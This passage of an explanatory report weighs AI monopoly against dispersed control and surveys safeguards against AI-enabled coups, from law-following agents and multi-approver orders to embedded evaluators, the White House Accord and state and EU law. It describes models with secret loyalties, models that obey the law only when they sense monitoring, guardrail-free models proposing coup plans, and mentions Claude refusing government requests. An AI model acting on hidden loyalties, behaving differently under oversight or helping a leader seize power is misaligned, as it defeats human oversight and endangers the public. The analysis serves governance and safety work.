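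| Who has the AI | Chance of a disaster in ten years |
| --- | --- |
| One average holder | 10% |
| Twenty average holders | 87% |
| Nineteen careful holders and one reckless one | 89% |
| The nineteen careful holders | 17% |
| The reckless holder alone | 86% |

The argument for a monopoly depends heavily on who gets it. If one holder of the AI is reckless, taking the AI away from that holder provides most of the safety benefit of a monopoly, while giving that holder the monopoly provides almost none.

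Holders can also check one another, but with twenty holders, these checks would have to cut each one's yearly risk from 1% to 0.05% to make the group as safe as a single average holder, which is a lot to expect. The formula also assumes that holders fail independently. If they all use models with the same flaw, they may all fail in the same year. This makes it less likely that any disaster happens in a given year, but a disaster that does happen could be much worse.

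The calculation also leaves out what a sole holder might do on purpose. If the holder has a 2% yearly chance of seizing permanent power, as well as the 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one of these within ten years is about 26%. This is still far below 87%, but people can rebuild after many disasters, and they might never recover from the seizure of power.

### Is attack really easier than defence?

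The 1% risk from each holder depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves. If defenders also have good AI, each holder could pose less risk as the number of holders grows.

This probably helps more against some weapons than others. Engineers can send a software repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to go through factories and clinics. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons. Defenders also need a defence against every cheap weapon, because an attacker needs only one that works. If AI made ten such weapons possible and each independently had a 90% chance of having a workable defence, the chance that all ten did would be about 35%.

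The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to attacks by individuals and small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. Measurement cannot settle this yet, because the weapons in question do not exist. Even one weapon without a defence would be a good reason to restrict the ability to make it, but would justify a monopoly over all advanced AI only if nobody could separate that ability from the other things advanced AI can do.

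A monopolist also has to enforce the monopoly. As training gets cheaper, more people can afford to build a dangerous model, so the monopolist has to watch more people. Bostrom describes a possible system of complete surveillance in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

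Bostrom does not say that governments should build this system, and he warns that it could protect despots from rebellion. His argument about timing is harder to dismiss, because such a system would take years to build and the warning might come only days before the first attack. A society that waits for proof may therefore act too late. He suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused, but everyone would then depend on whoever could switch it on.

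### One Western project or several?

A monopoly might also be safer because its owner could spend six months on safety tests without risking the loss of its customers to a competitor that skipped them. A single project would also have fewer networks to protect from thieves and more money to protect them with.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines these claims and finds most of them uncertain. Merging the Western projects would probably reduce racing between them, though teams inside one project can also compete. But competition also leads companies to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to appear more responsible. Regulation might restrain several companies without merging them.

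Concentrating control could either reduce or increase racing with China. Combining all the West's computing power might lengthen its lead and give it time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large government programme could be slow and bureaucratic. Politicians would also find it awkward to pause a project they had created to beat China.

A model would be harder to steal from one well-defended AI project than from the weakest of five, but the single project would be a more tempting target. China might put more effort into stealing from it and start sooner. Forethought therefore thinks merging projects is more likely to keep models away from weaker thieves than from the Chinese government.

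The clearest effect of centralizing AI development in a single project is that power would be more concentrated. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose a secret loyalty in the project's AI, and no competitor would force the project to sell its best model. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because there is only one president to deal with. Its founders could require it to sell access and limit its political activities, but it might later drop those rules, which would be easier than it is for a company to escape competition for its customers.

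Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it says that nobody should be very confident either way. It would change its mind if several projects proved impossible to secure, or if someone designed a single project that could reliably prevent a coup. Its conclusion also depends on how it ranks the dangers. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks an escaped AI is much more likely than a coup could accept most of the analysis and still prefer one project.

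Some people argue that AI development will end up in a single project anyway, because training will become too expensive for more than one. Forethought replies that the number of projects depends on revenue as well as cost. If a training run costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two projects can each take half the market and still make a profit.

### Should a democracy make sure it gets there first?

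*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else the "dominance doctrine". On this view, if democracies refused to compete, an autocracy would win and power would still be concentrated, so the democracies have to win first.

One of the writers they cite, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, proposes that the United States offer its rivals a deal once it is clear that the US will win the race. The rivals would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and in return the US would share the peaceful benefits and leave their internal affairs alone. A leading state that failed to get a deal might instead end the race by force. Amadori and colleagues describe how a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop every other AI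 programme by attacking or threatening to attack.

If one state is bound to dominate the world, a democracy is the better candidate because its government at least starts out with courts and elections that can restrain it. But domination may be avoidable. Nuclear weapons may still deter a state with much better AI, and rivals that foresee a decisive lead have reason to sabotage it.

China would also have to believe the offer. It would be accepting a permanent disadvantage in exchange for a promise that nobody could later enforce, and even a US president who wanted to keep the promise could not commit her successor to it.

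A democracy that wins the race may not stay one. Amadori and colleagues note that the winning state might not remain stable internally, so voters who support the race are trusting their own institutions to survive it.

### Is power a harm if nobody abuses it?

All of these arguments depend on what a monopoly's holder is likely to do. Philip Pettit, a leading defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, thinks this approach misses an important harm. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his definition, on which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will", whether or not they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans have equated freedom with not being under the power of anyone, "even a benevolent and protective despot".

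Suppose one man owns the only advanced AI, and hospitals, banks and schools all depend on it. He has never cut anyone off. A journalist who discovers that he cheated a business partner still has to consider that he could close her bank account and her son's school. If she drops the story, he has influenced her without doing anything, and that influence would not appear in statistics on abuse.

People who favour a monopoly can answer that a police force also has the power to interfere, and few republicans want to abolish the police. For Pettit the difference is whether the people subject to a power can control it. Citizens can sue the police or vote for a government that reforms them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this control has to be practical as well as formal. Independent central banks are acceptable partly because legislators can change their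 mandate, and sometimes do. A legal right to overrule the owner of a far more capable AI would be of little use if the overseers could not tell when to use it or make the owner obey.

A better reply is that dispersed control can also leave people at others' mercy. The journalist is still subject to arbitrary power if any of twenty strangers could destroy her city. Pettit's argument shows that a monopoly has a downside even under a kind owner, but not that avoiding it is worth an 87% chance of disaster. If attack is only slightly easier than defence, the case for accepting domination is much weaker.

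### Would the monopoly ever end?

If only one person or group controls the AI, they can make an honest mistake, and nobody else may be trying an alternative that would reveal it. Bostrom calls a world government a possible "single point of failure" for this reason. If a harmful ideology or an interest group captured such a government, the government might never allow an experiment that showed a better way.

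Competition for control of the monopoly may also favor ruthless people. Suppose there are ten candidates, nine decent and one ruthless. If all are equally likely to win, the ruthless one has a 10% chance. If his willingness to lie and threaten makes him three times as likely to win as any of the others, his chance rises to 25%. Treating all the candidates as equally likely to win therefore underestimates the danger.

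Past tyrants eventually fell, but they all needed other people's help, so their history may not show how long a ruler with a monopoly on AI would last. Suppose a dictatorship that depends on soldiers and officials has a 5% chance of falling each year, which gives it a 92% chance of falling within fifty years. If obedient AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.1%, the fifty-year chance would be about 5%. These rates are invented, and nobody has seen a regime that did not need supporters. The rulers of such a regime might still quarrel over the succession or lose control of their AI.

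The ruler might still treat people well. If AI makes an economy extremely productive, keeping everyone comfortable could cost a tiny fraction of its output, so even a mostly selfish ruler might pay for it. This makes the worst case look better than past tyrannies. But citizens would have no way to restore the payments if the ruler or an heir stopped them, or to correct a moral mistake the ruler did not recognise.

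### Could a few holders check one another?

Control could also be split among a few holders, rather than held by one or by twenty. With three average holders, each with a 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster, the chance of a disaster over ten years is 26%. Three would be as safe as one if watching each other cut each holder's yearly risk to about a third of 1%, which is easier to imagine than the reduction twenty would need.

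Dividing control among three holders works only if none of them gets far ahead. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across those countries. The main uncertainty is how the holders would behave. They might expose each other's misconduct, but they might also copy it to keep up, or agree to divide the world among themselves.

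### Could everyone have AI without its most dangerous abilities?

Bostrom gives the example of a government that allows a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for customers, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Researchers would still get the DNA they needed, and the companies could refuse to make a dangerous virus. An AI developer could similarly let everyone use its model for medical research but restrict help with weapons. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions are an early version of this.

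It is unclear whether developers can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones well enough, because much of the knowledge needed to cure a disease also helps someone spread it. The limits may also not last long if an open-weight model catches up a few months later, since its users may be able to remove its restrictions and nobody can recall the copies. That delay could be long enough to repair a computer network, but probably not to vaccinate the world.

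Someone also has to hold the restricted abilities, so this approach reduces the concentration of power but does not eliminate it. That is a big improvement on one owner controlling everything, unless the restricted abilities would let their owner take control of everything else.

### Joint international control

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a monopoly that no single country would own. The project would be based on Intelsat, which governments created to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the US and eight allies, including the countries that make essential chipmaking equipment, but not Taiwan. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train very large AI models outside the project without its permission.

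The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. A major decision, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The US could therefore block a major decision but not make one alone. To stop the US from taking over, half of the computing power would be outside American territory, and each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights. The leaders of every founding member would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Forethought admits that the US might refuse to accept these switches.

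The proposal does less for people whose governments don't join. Countries that obeyed the rules would receive a share of the profits and a promise that the project would respect their sovereignty, while those that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the main argument for a coalition of democracies is that it represents hundreds of millions of people instead of one ruler. Adding the rest of humanity would increase that number only about tenfold. This is a reasonable way to count viewpoints, but Pettit would object that the people left out would still live under a power they could not control.

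Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary. The draft treaty requires members to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This would let them postpone decisions that nobody yet knows how to make, and AI might help them make better ones.

But the project might by then be strong enough to ignore the treaty. Forethought acknowledges that if the first AGI project gained a decisive lead, giving power back would be "the project's choice". Ghana's officers gave up power because they needed other people's cooperation, but the governments in an AGI project might not need cooperation from outsiders. Outsiders would then have to hope that the members still needed one another. Splitting the model weights among the members would help only while no member could put them together or train a new model alone.

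The note's author has become less sure that an international project is a good idea since he first proposed it. He now expects a smaller intelligence explosion and thinks ordinary commercial pressure is more likely to produce AI that does what its makers intend. If he is right on both points, there is less reason to create a monopoly and then trust it to give up power.

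## Which safeguards would keep this power answerable?

Members of an international AI project might refuse to give up power once they no longer needed anyone outside it. Safeguards are more likely to succeed if they take effect earlier, while leaders still depend on soldiers, judges and competing suppliers.

Safeguards have to address AI that openly serves one leader, AI with a secret loyalty, exclusive access to the best AI, and decisions made too fast for anyone to check. Few safeguards help with all four. One that stops a chief executive may not work against a president, who can often change the rules or dismiss whoever enforces them.

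### Models that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that put the law above their owner's instructions. These agents would have legal duties but not the full rights of a legal person. A related article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any government power. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly criminal orders, and a leader who replaces them with AI removes that check. Law-following agents would restore part of it, and they could refuse an order as fast as anyone could give it.

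Someone still has to define "lawful", and some laws are themselves unjust. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses what an AI should do about laws like those that once supported slavery. An AI that obeys such laws may enforce them more thoroughly than people ever did, but if it chooses which laws to follow, people can no longer rely on the law applying equally to everyone. The paper mentions international human rights as a possible standard, but governments disagree about those too.

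A few narrow rules might be easier to apply. *AI-enabled coups* tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with any human insurrection. A machine can check which country it is in more easily than it can interpret a constitution. But under this rule, soldiers may die retaking an airfield from armed rebels when drones could have done it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want models to refuse to insert secret loyalties, because doing so may not be illegal.

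Refusals will sometimes be mistakes. If a military AI receives 10,000 lawful orders a day and wrongly refuses one in a thousand, it will refuse ten a day, some perhaps while troops are under fire. If the commander can override a refusal, a president plotting a coup probably can too, but if only a judge can, soldiers may die waiting for a ruling. One compromise would let people carry out a refused order themselves at once, but bar the AI from carrying it out until a judge overrides the refusal. This works only while the army still has people who can do the job.

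Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that a model could also obey the law only when there are signs that it is being monitored, and stop when oversight weakens. Developers can review logs for suspicious patterns, which helps against a plot that needs hundreds of requests. But in an army a single bad response might cause a catastrophe, so *AI-enabled coups* recommends keeping AI systems out of the military until they are much more robust.

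Developers have already tested part of this idea by training models to refuse some requests. The results for military use are discouraging. The D.C. Circuit cited Claude's refusals of government requests among its reasons for upholding Anthropic's exclusion from defence work. A model that refused only unlawful orders would still satisfy a contract for "any lawful use", but the Pentagon would probably insist on deciding which orders were unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step".

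### Making a secret loyalty harder to insert

Auditors often miss hidden aims, so developers also need to make them hard to create. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that one team write the model spec (the document that describes how the model should behave), another turn it into training data, and a third train the model. This would make it much harder for a conspirator on one team to add a hidden loyalty. After training, the company would compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and store it in several places. This would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty added before the fingerprint was computed.

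Companies also sometimes make research versions of their models without guardrails. A chief executive could ask one of these for a coup plan, or the model could suggest a coup as the best way to get what he wanted, even if he had never considered one. The company could require several people to approve each use, or avoid making such models. But researchers routinely retrain models in small ways, and any retraining can remove the guardrails. Davidson and his co-authors say this problem needs more research.

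Most of these rules depend on security staff who work for the person most likely to break them. Outside auditors could help if they saw the training data, the code and the record of every change to it. They could also have testers try to insert a secret loyalty into the model and see whether anyone noticed. These measures would not stop a president who openly asks for a loyal model. They also slow research, and the logs might become evidence against the company in court.

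### Several people to approve an order

An army could keep its chain of command and put junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that a general would still have to persuade the officers. Or it could require several people to approve orders before a large group of machines acts together. *AI-enabled coups* suggests requiring more approvers for bigger changes to the machines' objectives, and perhaps letting a court veto unlawful orders.

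Suppose each approver independently has a 20% chance of going along with an unlawful order and a 5% chance of being unreachable when a lawful order is urgent.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an unlawful order goes through | Chance that an urgent lawful order has to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 2.3% |

Requiring approval from four of five officers is slightly safer than requiring it from three of three, and it causes far fewer delays because an order can go ahead with one officer missing. But this comparison assumes that the officers judge independently. If the president appoints all five, she can choose people who will agree with her. Different institutions should therefore appoint them, and she should not be able to replace them during a crisis.

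The United States has long required two people to handle a nuclear weapon or launch a missile, but the president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement. Requiring more than one person's agreement usually delays military action by a few minutes. That delay would be unacceptable against a missile thirty seconds away, so the approvers would have to authorise automatic defence in advance, for a particular area and a limited time.

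### Several suppliers, and AI for the opposition

If three companies each supply a third of an army's drones, a secret loyalty in one company's software gives plotters control of only a third of them. That may still be enough to take the capital if the other two-thirds are built to do nothing in a crisis. But drones built to resist could start fighting one another over a false alarm. The three companies must also avoid relying on the same developer's AI to design their software. *AI-enabled coups* adds that autonomous weapons should have a simple off switch that does not depend on a neural network, though anyone who stole the code for the switch could disarm the army.

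Using several suppliers means more testing, more kinds of spare parts and more networks to secure. Insisting on several suppliers would be unreasonable if only one company's system could stop an attack already under way. The Pentagon can already get AI from more than one company. Having that choice protects the government from a disloyal supplier, but does less to protect citizens from the government, since a president can take an order that one supplier refuses to another.

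Exclusive access calls for giving other people the AI as well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would do this differently for each kind of ability:

- Several government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons, but few people would be able to use it.
- People who defend critical networks would get hacking tools before anyone else.
- A company's employees and auditors would share its AI for AI research, so that no small group could hide a loyalty from them.
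- Political parties, courts and the public would normally get AI that is good at strategy.

One safeguard is to give the legislature, including opposition parties, access to the same AI model as the executive. An opposition party could then get advice as good as the president's on an emergency decree. The main risk is leaks, which would be unacceptable if the shared system held war plans, but a legislature can use the same model as the defence ministry without seeing the ministry's files. Companies already give some users early access to cyber tools, as Anthropic did with Mythos, though its early government users were in the executive branch. A president could still classify a model to keep it from her opponents, so their right to use it would have to be in law.

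### What would it cost to slow down?

Refusals and approvals mostly restrict who can use AI for what. They would not help a reviewer who has seventeen seconds for each target.

A minimum review time for each case would keep this power answerable. Twenty people in the earlier headquarters could properly check 600 cases a day, so a twelve-minute minimum would cap approvals at that number until the headquarters hired more reviewers. Air traffic managers similarly hold aircraft on the ground when a controller's sector is full. But if 900 genuine targets, such as rocket launchers, appear in a day, 300 will escape, and some may kill soldiers the next day. The limit would be unacceptable for shooting down incoming missiles, and the exemption should name such targets, because an exemption for "emergencies" could soon include everything. The software could lock the approval button for twelve minutes,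 but only tests with planted errors would show whether the officer used the time to look at the evidence.

A compulsory delay makes more sense for acts that nobody can undo. Sweden requires one for constitutional changes, which parliament normally has to pass twice with an election in between. Suppose an army waits a day to recheck 1,000 planned strikes and finds ten buildings that are no longer military, while thirty other targets move away. It would lose few targets if most were bridges and bunkers, which cannot move, but may lose far more than thirty if most were mobile launchers. An army about to start a war can usually wait a day without losing surprise, as long as its plan stays secret. At Minab, a day's wait would have given somebody time to check the target against a recent photograph.

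The delay should also apply to changes in whom a military AI obeys. A coup depends on surprise, and an army seldom needs to make such a change urgently. A three-day wait with notice to the legislature would give opponents time to react. If the president is killed in a war, a succession list written in advance could take effect immediately.

Emergency powers could expire automatically, but deciding who may renew them is difficult. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because American presidents can renew such emergencies themselves every year. An expiry date restrains a leader much more if renewal needs a vote by the legislature, and if the AI loses its extra permissions when the vote fails. It would be unacceptable, however, for the army's defences to switch off because a missile attack had kept legislators from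 meeting. When the powers expire, the system should therefore go back to requiring human approval but keep missile defence running.

A legislature can act quickly, as South Korea's did in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late in the evening. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 members of the National Assembly had entered the building, some by climbing fences, and voted unanimously to end it. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. Many of the soldiers he had sent were plainly reluctant to use force, and robots in their place might not have been.

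Overseers could also use AI to keep up. Outside researchers tried this in August, when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' findings were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Better models may do better, but for now such tools can help inspectors decide where to look, not replace them. Using the tools does little military harm unless they send live plans to a legislature with weak computer security, in which case the inspectors should receive their copy a few days late.

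Each of these limits puts a country at a disadvantage against an enemy that has none, though the disadvantage is smaller if the limits apply mainly to planned attacks and domestic politics. A commander-in-chief can also repeal a limit that exists only in military orders, so limits on speed would need a law and an enforcer whom the president cannot dismiss.

### The evaluators inside AI companies

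Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, are the newest safeguard. Until recently, most outside testers saw only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies could also control what testers published. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

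In September, Amodei published an essay calling for embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to having them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies have carried out these commitments quite differently.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

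The weak point of outside evaluation is the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies also run a joint business group, although an open letter from a group of evaluators opposed significant commercial ties of this kind.

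OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will send six people for four months, and Transluce, another research group, will stay for six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may interview and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over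 time.

An outsider who hears what employees say to one another is more likely to discover a plot than one who meets only approved staff. But neither company set up its programme to look for plots. Apollo, for example, will check whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. That check could miss a model that helps a chief executive seize power, because the model may be doing what its developer intends.

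The evaluators could still help with the problem of companies having exclusive access to their unreleased models. If they reported how good those models were, governments and competitors would have a better idea of a company's real lead. The evaluators are less likely to learn how governments use AI. METR is not allowed to see Anthropic's customer data, and Anthropic itself cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude.

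### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results.

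Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Regulators might still punish a company that advertised audits it never had, since American law prohibits deceiving customers.

Officials and the signatories met again on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" hold the board committee's first meeting by the same day. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, though the White House has announced no penalty for missing them.

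The accord focuses on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without authorization. A company could pass every audit while giving its founder sole use of its best model. The accord also does not limit the government's use of AI. The official task force following up on it includes Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic's restrictions.

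Under another voluntary arrangement, the federal government examines frontier models before release. Outsiders have had trouble judging this arrangement because officials kept the rules private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

### What do American states and the EU require?

Several American states have passed binding laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits. California has created a system for validating AI auditors, so that a company cannot call just any auditor independent.

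States can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general took OpenAI to court in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit has a big advantage over the accord because it does not need the company's consent.

These laws could reveal dangerous models that companies keep to themselves, and an audit might turn up signs of tampering. But the laws regulate developers, and a state generally cannot tell the federal government how to run its army. The state laws also may not last. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, though the proposal was not law in July. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and independent evaluation. A bill from Senator Bernie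 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI, Common Dreams reports. Trump could veto that bill even if Congress passed it.

The EU's AI Act applies to both AI developers and governments. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that do not. Public authorities may not use AI to give citizens a "social score", for example, and police must meet strict conditions before using live facial recognition in public.

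The EU's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. It therefore doesn't cover an army that uses AI to choose targets or an intelligence agency that uses it to choose whom to watch, though it does cover a police force that uses an army's system for ordinary crime. EU governments wanted to keep control of their own security, but the excluded uses are the ones where AI could give a leader the most power.

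### Who can hold a government to the rules?

American forces must already obey the Constitution, the laws of war, surveillance law and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But none of the new American measures sets binding limits on how the president or the Pentagon uses AI. The evaluators and the accord depend on companies' consent, and the state laws apply to developers.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They put some hope in contracts between companies and governments, which would be easier to introduce than new laws. They argue that a government cannot unilaterally remove terms that a company enforces technically. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon counts against relying on such contracts. The Pentagon never removed the company's terms, but it did not need to once it had other suppliers.

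The better argument for safeguards is that leaders may consider a coup only if they see an easy opportunity. A president who would need the cooperation of four of five independent officers, a new supplier and a vote in the legislature may never try. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to accept limits while they do not know who will control the strongest AI, since it might be one of their rivals. That reason weakens once somebody has a clear lead.

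The table assumes that people apply each safeguard as designed.

| Safeguard | Loyalty to one leader | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access | Speed | Binds a head of state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law-following AI | Yes, in clear cases | **Gap** | Partly | Partly | Only if she cannot replace the model |
| Audits and divided duties | **Gap** | Partly | **Gap** | **Gap** | No |
| Several approvers | Yes | Partly | **Gap** | Partly | Only if others appoint them |
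| Several suppliers | **Gap** | Partly | Partly | **Gap** | No |
| Shared access | **Gap** | Partly | Yes | Partly | Only if a law requires it |
| Minimum review times and delays | Partly | **Gap** | **Gap** | Yes | Only with a law and an outside enforcer |
| Expiring emergency powers | Partly | **Gap** | **Gap** | Partly | Yes, if the legislature must renew them |
| AI tools for overseers | **Gap** | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only if they can get the records |
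| Embedded evaluators | **Gap** | Partly | Partly | **Gap** | No |
| White House Accord | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** | No |
| US state laws | **Gap** | Partly | Partly | **Gap** | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly | **Gap** | Partly | Partly | In civilian uses only |
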